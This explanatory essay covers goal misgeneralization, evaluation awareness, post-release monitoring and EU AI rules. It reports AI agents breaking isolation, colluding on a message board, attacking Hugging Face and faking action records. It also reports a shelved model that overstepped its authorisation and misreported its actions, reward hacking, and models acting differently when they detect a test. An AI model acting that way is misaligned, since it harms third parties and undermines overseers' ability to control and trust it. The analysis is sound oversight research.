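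This is a mild case, because the model nearly always did what the prompt asked when the door was gone. The key was more of a distraction than a replacement for the goal. But a mild tendency is easy to miss. A tester who ran the version without a door only ten times would have a 16% chance of never seeing the model pick up the key.

### A procedure for testers

A tester at the benefits office could use the same approach, starting with a list of candidate proxies, meaning anything that usually accompanied urgent need in the training data. To find them, she can ask staff how urgent claims tend to arrive and read the provider's recorded assumptions about its data. Her list might include the covering letter, the claimant's postcode, the length of the file and the word "eviction".

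Next, she builds cases that separate each proxy from urgent need. For the covering letter, she takes 50 urgent claims and 50 that can wait, and prepares two copies of each, one with a letter and one without. Before running them, she writes down which copies she would expect the software to pick out under each goal. If its goal is to find urgent need, it would pick out both copies of every urgent claim, and if its goal is to find letters, it would pick out every copy with a letter.

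She then records which prediction fits. The results here are invented.

| Claims picked out as urgent | With a letter | Without a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent need | 49 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| No urgent need | 47 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

The effect of each factor is the average change it makes while the other stays the same:

effect of the letter = ½ [(0.98 − 0.08) + (0.94 − 0.02)] = 0.91

effect of urgent need = ½ [(0.98 − 0.94) + (0.08 − 0.02)] = 0.05

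A letter raises a claim's chance of selection by 91 percentage points, while real need raises it by only 5. The software's overall accuracy on the 200 files is 52.5%, which on its own would look like guesswork. On ordinary claims, where letters and need nearly always go together, the software would still score close to 98%.

A letter also adds a page, so the software might be responding to the length of the file. The tester can check this by attaching a bus timetable instead. If the timetable doesn't change the software's output, length is not the explanation. The permeable wall was the same kind of control in CoinRun.

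Finally, she checks that the software could have pursued the intended goal. Following Shah and colleagues' definition, she asks the provider to attach letters at random to perhaps 300 claims and briefly tune a copy of the software on them. If the tuned copy judges 93% of new claims correctly, the software already had most of the skill it needed, and its failure was goal misgeneralization. If the copy still does little better than chance, the software probably can't recognise urgent need from a claim, and the provider has to improve that skill first.

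The grid experiment shows why this check matters. Arghal and colleagues also reconstructed the model's representation of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. A tester who saw only the behaviour might have thought that the model was pursuing a different goal, when it was pursuing the right goal but misrepresented where that goal was.

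### A proxy that nobody listed

Suppose the tester had listed the postcode, the length of the file and the word "eviction" as suspected proxies, but not the covering letter. The software would pass every test, and the robustness file would accurately record that it relied on none of them. A regulator could easily read this as evidence that the software had learned the right goal, although the tests would have ruled out only the proxies on the list.

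A longer list takes little more work to test. The tester can vary 20 features at random across the same 200 files, so that about half the files have each feature, and then estimate each one's effect. She doesn't need a reason to suspect the letter, as long as she includes it in the list. But no list can cover everything that might appear in a written claim. Comparing retrained copies doesn't require a list, although, as with the exam software, every copy may have learned the same proxy.

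### Models that recognise a test

Even a complete list of proxies would not be enough for a model that can recognise when it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The benefits software lacks this ability, but a large language model may have it. Suppose the office used a language model that had learned to judge need when someone seemed to be checking its work, and to look for the letter otherwise. The goal it pursued would then depend on whether someone seemed to be checking. The tester is checking in every case she builds, so she couldn't vary this factor unless the model mistook some of her cases for real claims.

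Some researchers measure evaluation awareness by asking models directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from a test or from real use. The models' AUC, the chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real session, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, since a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted.

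Other researchers count how often models mention a test unprompted. Li and colleagues cite two results from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of some runs, and Anthropic reported that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave models simulated research work inside an AI company. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the scenario might be a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered without reasoning first, and in 36.3% when it reasoned. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% without reasoning and 17.1% with it. These rates depend so heavily on the scenario that comparisons between studies mean little.

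A model can mention tests less often without being less aware of them. When Souly and colleagues asked directly, the Opus version was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models whose internal activity anyone can inspect. In every model, that activity distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance, but at least 93.9% of the models' answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness.

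### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The evidence that models behave better because they recognise a test is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test unprompted also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. The link may not be causal, because a suspicious request may prompt both the refusal and the remark. To test this, researchers have altered the internal activity that goes with recognising a test. In one experiment on Sonnet 4.5, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. The altered activity may also have carried other information, such as whether the content seemed suspicious, so recognising the test may not fully explain the change.

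Other studies found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. The compliance gap is the difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on the setting it believes it is in. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, but it examined the change in behaviour in depth in just one model.

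Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave more safely or less safely. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when the consequences seem unreal. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the test measured its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the test measured its limits. An assessor therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from a safety score.

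Li and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of evaluation awareness beside every safety result. Sometimes the result may not be worth reporting. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. Souly and colleagues found that none of four models sabotaged safety research, but they warn that a model might do so only when confident it wouldn't be caught.

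*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests that models cannot distinguish from real settings. Souly and colleagues came close to this for everyday coding tasks. They based their simulated sessions on real ones, and even the model best at telling them apart identified the simulation in only 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, partly because people rarely give models such high-stakes work.

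Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by the task itself distorts a test less if the system gets the same tasks in use, because it would be just as suspicious there. The benefits office could meet this condition by testing a language model on real claims with the covering letters removed, since these would look much like the claims that arrive every day.

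## Monitoring after release

A model may behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Monitoring it in real use avoids this weakness of stress tests, because real use has fewer such signs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives this as one reason for measuring systems after release. Monitoring can also catch changes that testers did not anticipate. But the monitors that need the fewest resources watch only the data going into a system, and they are a poor guide to whether it has a wrong goal.

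A hypothetical lender buys software to approve or refuse small loans. The intended purpose is to approve people who can afford the repayments. Half the applicants in the training data could afford them. Almost all of that half were paid on a fixed day each month, and almost none of the others were, so the software learned to approve people with a fixed payday. This is goal misgeneralization because each file also lists income and debts, and quick tuning would get the software to judge affordability from those. Assessing people's creditworthiness is one of the EU AI Act's listed uses, so the software is assumed here to be high-risk.

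### The duty to monitor

Under Article 72 as amended, providers must set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*). It must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the product's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate whether the product still meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. Since the Act defines performance by the intended purpose, a provider that checks only how consistently its software approves fixed paydays isn't monitoring performance in the Act's sense.

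Article 72 leaves the choice of measurements to a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to set a template and a list of required elements by 2 February 2026. In the Digital Omnibus, the EU replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the template as voluntary. A document from the Council of the EU presents the removal of a harmonised plan as a gain in flexibility. The drawback is that a binding list could have made every provider check the results of its system's decisions, whereas a provider may now try to justify a plan that covers little more than inputs.

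The starting date for regulated products is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, lists Article 72 as applying to AI in those products from 2 August 2026. If that is right, their providers must already monitor compliance with requirements that won't bind them until August 2028.

In the meantime, Spain's agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to post-market monitoring. It advises providers to choose indicators from their risk assessment, give each one an acceptable range and set an alert for values outside it. Its minimum list of indicators includes the number of predictions per minute, the error rate, and changes in the inputs' basic statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation. A range can easily be too wide to help. In AESIA's example of a system that reads text,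 the average input is 6.8 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and the acceptable range is 1 to 100, so the average could grow tenfold without an alert.

### Measuring input drift

*Input drift* is a measurable change over time in the data that a deployed system receives. To detect it, the lender's provider compares a reference sample, such as 10,000 applications set aside from the training data, with live data, such as last month's 1,000 applications. It sorts both into the same bins, calculates a distance between the two samples, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a chosen level.

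One common distance is the *population stability index*. Let *e* be the share of the reference sample that falls in a bin and *a* the share of the live data in the same bin. Then

index = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a* / *e*)

with the sum running over all bins. The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so a bin adds to the score whether it grows or shrinks. Two identical samples score 0. An empty bin in one sample would make the score infinite, so engineers merge it with a neighbour or give it a tiny share.

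Now the region's largest employer starts paying its staff at the end of every shift instead of once a month. They earn as much as before, but the share of applicants with a fixed payday falls from 50% to 40%. The index for that feature is

(0.4 − 0.5) ln(0.4 / 0.5) + (0.6 − 0.5) ln(0.6 / 0.5) ≈ 0.022 + 0.018 ≈ 0.04

The customary alarm level is 0.1, so nobody gets an alert. Yet the software now wrongly refuses one applicant in ten.

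The change is large enough to detect, because chance alone would typically produce a score of about 0.001 with samples of this size. The provider could lower the alarm level to 0.02, but would then get many alerts about harmless seasonal changes if each file has 200 fields.

### Alarms without errors, errors without alarms

The proxy and the intended goal can still lead to the same decisions after a large drift. Suppose a factory closes instead, and many applicants have to take casual work. The share with a fixed payday falls from 50% to 20%, which gives a score of 0.42, about ten times as high as before. But the people who lost their steady jobs can't afford the loan, so refusing them is correct.

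In a third case, interest rates rise. The same kinds of people apply as before, but one applicant in ten has a fixed payday and can no longer afford the higher repayments. The software approves them all, and the index stays at 0.

| What happens | Index for the payday | Wrong decisions | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factory closes | 0.42 | Almost none | The inputs |
| An employer pays after every shift | 0.04 | About 10% | The inputs, in a way that separates the goal from the proxy |
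| Interest rates rise | 0 | About 10% | The right answer for some inputs |

AESIA's robustness guide expresses this difference in terms of probability, where *X* is the inputs and *Y* is the right answer. Data drift is a change in *P*(*X*), the mix of inputs. What AESIA calls model drift is a change in *P*(*Y* | *X*), the probability that each answer is right given the inputs. Higher interest rates cause model drift, since the same file now calls for a different decision. Even software that had learned to judge affordability would make mistakes until someone updated it, so these mistakes are not evidence that it learned the wrong goal.

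The new pay system is harder to classify. Anyone who reads the whole file would give each applicant the same answer as before, so *P*(*Y* | *X*) has not changed. But the software uses only the payday, and among people without a fixed payday, the share who can afford the loan has risen from almost none to about one in six. So although only the inputs have changed for a careful human reader, the right answer has changed for software that relies on the payday as a proxy.

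A monitor that checks combinations of features would do better in this case. If the share of people with a comfortable income and irregular paydays rises from 0.1% in the reference sample to 10%, that bin alone adds 0.46 to the index. When the factory closes, the bin adds nothing, because the people with irregular paydays also have low incomes. But 200 fields make 19,900 pairs, and a proxy may diverge from the goal only in a combination of three or four fields.

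### A revealed goal and a changed goal

The loan software's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, stay the same after release. It approved people with fixed paydays on its first day and still does. The employer's new pay system revealed what the software had learned. The word "drift" is therefore misleading, as is AESIA's term "model drift", because both suggest that the system has changed. AESIA attributes model drift to changes in the environment.

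The provider can check whether the software has changed by running saved applications through it again. If every decision matches the original, the software has not changed, and restoring an earlier version with the same weights won't help. The provider also can't plausibly claim that a sound product wore out, since the fault was there at the time of sale.

An input alarm can still be useful if it leads someone to investigate. In an example from AESIA, a promotion system's monitor, which measures only inputs, sends an alert when the recorded ethnic mix of employees shifts noticeably from its historical average. The team investigates and finds that the system's historical data make it less likely to promote employees of a certain ethnicity or gender than others with similar qualifications.

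AESIA often recommends retraining in response to drift, though it acknowledges that this isn't always feasible. The lender's recent files would be excellent training data, because about 10% of them are disambiguating examples. But if the provider labels every refused applicant as unable to pay, retraining will strengthen the wrong goal, as with the triage system that learned from dispatch records. AESIA suggests training on a control sample of cases that human experts have decided.

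The goal itself can change in a system that keeps learning, as it did in the tree-chopping agent. The Act's feedback-loop duty partly addresses this. Because the system's weights change, the same file may get a different decision next month. AESIA's advice to keep a history of test results suits such systems. Accuracies of 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.2% in three consecutive tests are all comfortably above a minimum of 98%, but together they show a decline.

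### Goal drift in long tasks

A language model agent's weights usually stay fixed during a task, but its context, the text it works from, grows with every step. The agent may therefore treat the same choice differently late in a task than it would have at the start. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such agents, lists "value drift over extended operation" separately from goal misgeneralization.

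Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this kind of drift in a simulated stock market. Each agent managed a fictional firm's portfolio, with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal. For example, an agent with the emissions goal might read that competitors were earning more, or hear from stakeholders who wanted the firm to focus on profits. No message contained a direct instruction to change goals. Once an agent began acting against its goal, it also received news praising the new strategy.

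The researchers divided the stocks into two groups, one for each goal. Let φ be the money that an agent invests in stocks serving its assigned goal, divided by the money it has available. They compared φ in a run with these messages to φ in a baseline run without them:

drift = max(0, φ<sub>baseline</sub> − φ<sub>pressure</sub>)

An agent that put 80% of its money into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. Each test's score is an average over 20 random seeds.

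The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Drift fell significantly for every model and both goals with a stronger prompt, which described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore the other completely. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent.

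Some of this behaviour may have been sensible. A portfolio manager who hears repeatedly from the firm's stakeholders might reasonably conclude that the firm's priorities have changed, and the weaker prompt didn't rule that out. The score also counts only movement away from the goal, so random variation between runs pushes the average above zero. This could explain very small scores but is unlikely to explain one of 0.93. The four models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current agents.

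The same study includes a test that is harder to explain as deference to stakeholders. The researchers told agents to pursue profits temporarily, for instance until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions and explicitly to sell their high-emission stocks. Besides new purchases, the researchers measured how much of the final portfolio still consisted of stocks from the first phase, compared with the baseline. All four models drifted more after a longer first phase, though by very different amounts. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents become more prone to continuing earlier patterns as the context grows.

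Whether these agents changed their goals depends partly on how a goal is defined. The researchers make no claims about the agents' internal states. Within a single task, the agent's behaviour fits one goal at the start and another later, but one could say that training had taught the models to go along with whatever their context favoured, and that a long task revealed this. Restarting with an empty context might restore the first goal, though no restart would do this for the loan software. A test of the first few steps could therefore miss the failure, so someone has to watch the whole task.

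### Watching actions and outcomes

An input monitor on the trading agent would record ordinary news and emails. An *action monitor*, which records what a system does, would show the agent buying the wrong stocks. An *outcome monitor* records what happens as a result, such as the emissions of the companies in the portfolio.

For the loan software, the simplest action monitor adds little. The approval rate falls from 50% to 40%, so the index is 0.04 again. Breaking approvals down by employer would help, because approvals for the largest employer's staff suddenly drop to almost zero.

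Monitoring repayments would mislead the lender, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The people whom the software still approves repay as reliably as before, so the record looks excellent even while the software rejects good applicants. AESIA similarly points out that if 96 of every 100 employees the promotion system recommends deserve promotion, that figure leaves out the system's mistakes about everyone else.

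AESIA's control sample addresses this problem. In its promotion example, staff decide some cases by the old procedure, and the provider compares their decisions with the system's. The lender could ask experienced staff to review 30 randomly chosen refusals each month, without telling them what the software decided. After the employer's change, they would find about five applicants in each sample who could afford the loan, and the chance of finding none is 0.4%. At half an hour per file, the review would take 15 hours a month. Nobody would have to suspect the payday as a proxy beforehand, which is a major advantage over tests that start from a list of proxies.

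Rarer errors take many more reviews to find. If only one refusal in 1,000 were wrong, staff would have to review about 3,000 files, which would take 1,500 hours, for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong refusal. The reviewers' judgement also has to be independent of the software's proxy, because reviewers who also distrust irregular paydays will approve its wrong refusals.

When the right answers aren't available, AESIA suggests estimating a system's accuracy from its confidence in its own predictions. This takes much less work, but it would fail here. The software's confidence is as high as ever when it refuses people with irregular paydays, so the estimated accuracy would stay near 100%.

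Outcomes also take time to appear. AESIA notes that a company can't tell whether a promotion was a mistake until it sees how the employee performs, and a loan may take years to repay. In the meantime, a system's decisions can change who uses it. If the shift workers hear about the refusals and stop applying, the share of applicants with a fixed payday returns to 50% and the errors disappear from the figures, although the software still has the wrong goal. AESIA advises providers to be careful when results improve without any change to the system.

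American officials have so far described these difficulties more than solved them. NIST noted in its 2023 framework that organisations often use ongoing testing or monitoring to confirm that a deployed system is "performing as intended". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. In the resulting report, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The one closest to goal misgeneralization is functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended. They list detecting drift as one of its challenges. Workshop participants complained that they lacked standards, often didn't know what to monitor, and had no clear plan for responding to anomalies.

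The report also describes problems with detailed records of what a system did, which an input monitor partly avoids. These records are more informative, but they reveal more about the system's users. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and promises to customers may also prevent sharing. These limits could be a serious obstacle under Article 72, because the provider has to do the monitoring but the lender holds the repayment records.

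Rao and colleagues also found that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with fast, complex systems, and that organisations struggle to hire qualified people. Workshop participants asked how human review should work alongside a language model judge. The judge could check every trade an agent makes, but someone would still have to compare a sample of its verdicts with human verdicts, since it may also have learned a proxy instead of the intended goal.

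## The EU code for general-purpose models and the Hugging Face attack

In the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which accompanies the EU AI Act and dates from July 2025, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues list a wrong goal separately from poor performance. Of the ten "propensities", or behavioral tendencies of a model, the first is "misalignment with human intent" and the sixth is "lack of performance reliability". A company can report the two problems separately under the Code, whereas under Article 15 of the Act a lawyer has to argue that a system with a wrong goal has lost accuracy or robustness.

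The list also includes discriminatory bias, "lawlessness", harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals, and "colluding" with other AI systems. The code lists capabilities, such as the skill to carry out cyberattacks, separately, which is close to the distinction between competence and aim. But "misalignment with human intent" is broader than goal misgeneralization, because it also covers a model that faithfully learned a badly written reward.

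### Which models and which risks

The chapter covers only general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations (Chan, 2026, *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*). Training software that sorts benefit claims or approves loans would normally take far fewer. Signing the Code is voluntary and does not prove compliance with the Act. But the European Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain how their own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code.

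Samwald and colleagues treat propensities as possible sources of systemic risk. They list four such risks that every signatory has to assess, including loss of control, which they describe as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A wrong goal therefore matters under the Code only if it could contribute to a risk on that scale, and Gopher's tendency to ask needless questions would not.

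The Code also gives propensities less weight than capabilities when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define risk tiers by what a model can do, and allows them to add what it tends to do. Two models with equal hacking skills could fall in the same tier even if only one stays within its instructions. The company must still consider everything it learned from its evaluations, which must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

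### Writing down the intended behaviour

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on it. Under Measure 7.1, this report includes a specification of how the company intends the model to operate. The specification covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, which is the standing text a model receives before a user writes anything. A specification can settle questions that an intended purpose like "helps programmers" leaves open, such as whether the model may use a password it happens to find.

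Chan, who wrote his brief for the research organisation GovAI, thinks the specification exists to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards suit the risks. From this he derives four criteria:

- The specification should include every intended behaviour that significantly affects systemic risk.
- Its principles should be detailed enough to show what they permit. A ban on helping people obtain weapons, for example, leaves it unclear whether the model may give general facts about them.
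- It should explain how the model should handle significant conflicts.
- It should contain the system prompts for all the company's own products that use the model.

The first criterion would have caught an omission in an earlier version of Anthropic's principles for its Claude models, which did not cover how independently the model may act. Chan suggests that the AI Office look for such gaps by comparing a specification with other evidence of what the company wants, such as advertisements for a model's ability to work by itself.

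The criterion on conflicts is the most useful for finding wrong goals, because a conflict between two principles, such as "finish the task" and "use only permitted tools", can serve as a disambiguating example. Chan counts more than 800 potential conflicts among the principles in OpenAI's specification, so he would require companies to address only the significant ones. However, all four criteria assess only the document, so a company could meet them even if its model had learned something other than what the document describes.

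### The attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, told them to use only one specified flaw in each task, and warned that any other route would fail. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

The isolation failed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to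 release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI states in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

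The two reports differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI describes them as trying to find or steal solutions. METR judged that they seemed to attack mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already knew how to produce the answers the scorer expected, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to disqualify them for getting those answers the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

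METR's account is the more convincing one because it explains why agents that already had answers kept going. One weakness is that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and couldn't rule out that a model involved in the attack had given a misleading picture of it.

### Two reports on one incident

If OpenAI had to report the incident in terms of robustness rather than propensities, the results would look excellent. The agents moved from a closed test to the open internet and an unfamiliar company's systems without losing any skill. METR found that, as a group, they reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached. If they had fooled the scorer, their measured accuracy would have risen. A cybersecurity section modelled on Article 15 would not reveal the problem either, because it would cover attacks on the system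 and not attacks by it.

| What happened | Robustness report | Propensity report |
|---|---|---|
| Agents worked in unfamiliar systems for days | Skill fully retained | Agents continued beyond the limits of their task |
| About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | No entry | Misalignment with human intent, and lawlessness |
| Agents divided up the work on a message board | No entry, or improved performance | Colluding |
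| About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of actions | A fault in record-keeping | Deception |

The propensity report would also record that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which closely matches the first item on the Code's list.

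The propensity is harder to quantify because it depends on which agents are counted. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. But if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face. A report that gave only one of these figures would be misleading.

The figure also depends on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. That is reassuring about the products, but a propensity measured under one prompt may be a poor guide to the model's behavior under another.

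### Bad reward or wrong generalization

Neither report would explain why the agents behaved this way. Their behavior counts as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition only if they could have done what OpenAI intended and their training reward was correct.

OpenAI intended the agents to stay within their limits as well as complete the task, and an agent can always stop and report that it has found no solution. The first condition may therefore hold even though the task was impossible. The hundredfold drop suggests that models could stay within their limits without further training, although the surrounding software may account for some of the drop.

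The condition about reward is more difficult. If training rewards only solved tasks, an agent that respects the limits and one that would ignore them if necessary can get the same reward on a solvable task. On an impossible task, an agent that stops and one that breaks the rules but still fails both get nothing. Such training never favours stopping, even if every reward in it is correct. An agent could therefore learn the goal of solving the task by any means, which would be goal misgeneralization.

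OpenAI's training failed to discourage rule-breaking and sometimes even rewarded it. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and the probing of systems outside the task both became more common during the training runs for the research model. It calls the behaviour reward hacking, which is specification gaming aimed at a numerical reward.

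The message board is a better candidate for goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes that agents began using improvised channels because they generalized from that training. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own task. That is odd behaviour for an agent seeking only its own score, though METR found that agents often recruited others with little budget left, which had less to lose. OpenAI also found that later training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which may have started as a wrong generalization.

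On the present evidence, a badly specified reward is the better explanation for the rule-breaking, and goal misgeneralization probably explains how the unauthorised cooperation began. A retraining experiment could test this. Let *r* be the rate at which agents leave their permitted environment, and *r*<sub>0</sub> the rate for copies trained in the same way except that breaking the rules never earns credit. Then

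share due to faulty rewards = (*r* − *r*<sub>0</sub>) / *r*

If, hypothetically, the rate fell from 5% to 1%, faulty rewards would account for 80% of the behaviour, and the other 20% might be goal misgeneralization. OpenAI would need several copies of each kind to allow for chance, which would be very expensive.

It would take less work to check the order of events in the training records. If agents often broke the rules before any of them had been rewarded for it, generalization is the more likely cause. The rising rates that OpenAI reports don't establish the cause, since growing skill could also raise them.

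An outside team would need access to do either. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether the misbehaviour resulted from particular reinforcement learning. In this case, that question was outside the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI. METR also couldn't query the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. If METR had been able to query it, it could have given the model solvable tasks next to an open message board. If agents had still joined in, the impossible tasks would not have fully explained the behaviour.

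### Duties before release

Article 15 covers high-risk systems that a provider puts on the market, so it would not cover a research model being tested. The Code (Samwald et al.) applies earlier, committing signatories to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. Signatories run lighter evaluations at chosen points, such as stages of development, and may continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable.

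Signatories also have to report serious incidents at any stage. After a serious cybersecurity breach, a company must submit an initial report within five days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents' activity was probably connected with the breach at Hugging Face, so a signatory in that position would have had until 25 July. A later report must analyse the root cause, including the factors that contributed to the model's outputs. The AI Office could reasonably count training among those factors.

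A signatory must also reassess its whole safety framework after a near miss that suggests a model's risks are not acceptable. OpenAI arguably had a near miss on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in the same kind of test. According to OpenAI, its staff traced the activity to an improvised message board and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The main gap concerns the specification of intended behaviour. Companies include it in the report they send before putting a model on the market, but OpenAI never meant to sell the research model. A signatory could therefore test such a model without telling the AI Office how the model should behave. An incident like this one is a reason to update the report for a model already on sale, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

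### A release stopped over conduct

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because of how it behaved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

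According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at keeping to the limits that users set, so lack of skill was not the reason for stopping the launch. Performance alone would have favoured release, and risk tiers might have too, unless the new skills had pushed the model into a higher tier. The Code allows a company to include a standard for conduct in its tiers but doesn't require one.

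Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, because reports of the decision give neither a score nor a threshold. Such measurements can also conflict. OpenAI had described the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both findings could be correct, since the tests may have covered different situations.

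The cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour is still unknown, and OpenAI plans to investigate it. One clue is that the model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", giving up when a task gets hard. If OpenAI rewarded persistence on tasks where carrying on was always permitted, the model may have learned to carry on even without permission, which would be goal misgeneralization. If some of the rewarded runs went beyond what the user allowed, the reward itself was flawed, as it was for the agent that copied the software.

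## Whether rules on behaviour are enough

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped its limits in tests, although the company did not know why it had done so. Perhaps regulators also do not need to know what goal a system has learned, as long as they have good rules on behaviour.

Suppose a railway buys software that checks the code running its signals and labels each program as sound or faulty. One engineer labelled the training examples, all correctly. The software may have learned to find faults or to predict the engineer's verdict. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example that does not involve a railway.

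### The case for judging behaviour

Faulty signal code endangers passengers only if the software fails to catch it. Two versions of the software that gave every possible program the same label would be equally dangerous, whatever went on inside them, so it would be arbitrary to ban only one. The leading definitions of goal misgeneralization, including DeepMind's, are also behavioural.

A regulator can measure behaviour by testing the software on programs with known faults and counting the wrong labels. Nobody can yet determine a system's goal with similar confidence, so a law that required the right goal would be hard to enforce.

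The formal theory supports, up to a point, the view that rules on behaviour are enough. Friedl and colleagues define an agent by how it would act in every situation it could face, so a wrong goal always affects behaviour in at least one of them. But a regulator sees the agent in only a small sample of those situations.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

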